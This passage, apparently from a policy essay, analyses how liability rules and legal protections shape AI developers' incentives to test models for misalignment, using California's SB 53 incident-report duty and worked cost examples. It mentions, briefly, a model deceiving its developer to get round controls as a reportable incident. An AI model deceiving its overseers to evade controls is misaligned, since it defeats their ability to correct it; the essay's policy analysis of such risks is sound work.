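Another approach is to make findings less damaging to the developer. SB 53 does this in a small way. Developers must file an incident report if a model deceives them to get round their controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. Officials still see the reports, whereas some environmental audit privileges let companies keep their findings from regulators.

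Stronger protection could stop courts from punishing a developer more harshly because it had tested. In the version of the worked example where a finding raised the private cost of harm from 40 to 90, this would remove most of the loss from testing for a developer that was free to release its model anyway. But it wouldn't help a developer whose release the finding blocks, because no one can sue over harm the model would have done if released. That developer needs repair to be less burdensome. For example, a regulator could promise to reassess repaired models quickly to reduce the delay.

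Critics of protection can object that it might shelter negligence, and the example supports this. Suppose a developer is immune from liability for any fault it reports and may still release the model. It now gains 1.9 by testing, because finding a fault removes its liability for 40 of expected harm. It would test, report the misalignment and release the model anyway, without spending 10 on a repair it would have made if it were liable.

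The protection should therefore depend on what the developer does next. A law could stop litigants from using a finding to prove what the developer knew, but only if the developer promptly reported the fault and either repaired it or held the model back. A developer that released the model unrepaired would face the full 90. Developers would still have a reason not to test when repair is expensive. If repair costs 60, testing leaves the developer 1.7 worse off, because it would rather risk 40 than learn of a fault and have to spend 60.

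Courts could close that gap with imputed knowledge, which means treating a developer that skipped reasonable tests as though it knew about the fault. The developer would then lose 90 even if it didn't know, and testing would leave it 3.3 better off, so it would have a reason to test even though it disliked what it might find. But courts would need to know what counts as a reasonable test for misalignment, and California, New York and the EU have largely left developers to decide that.
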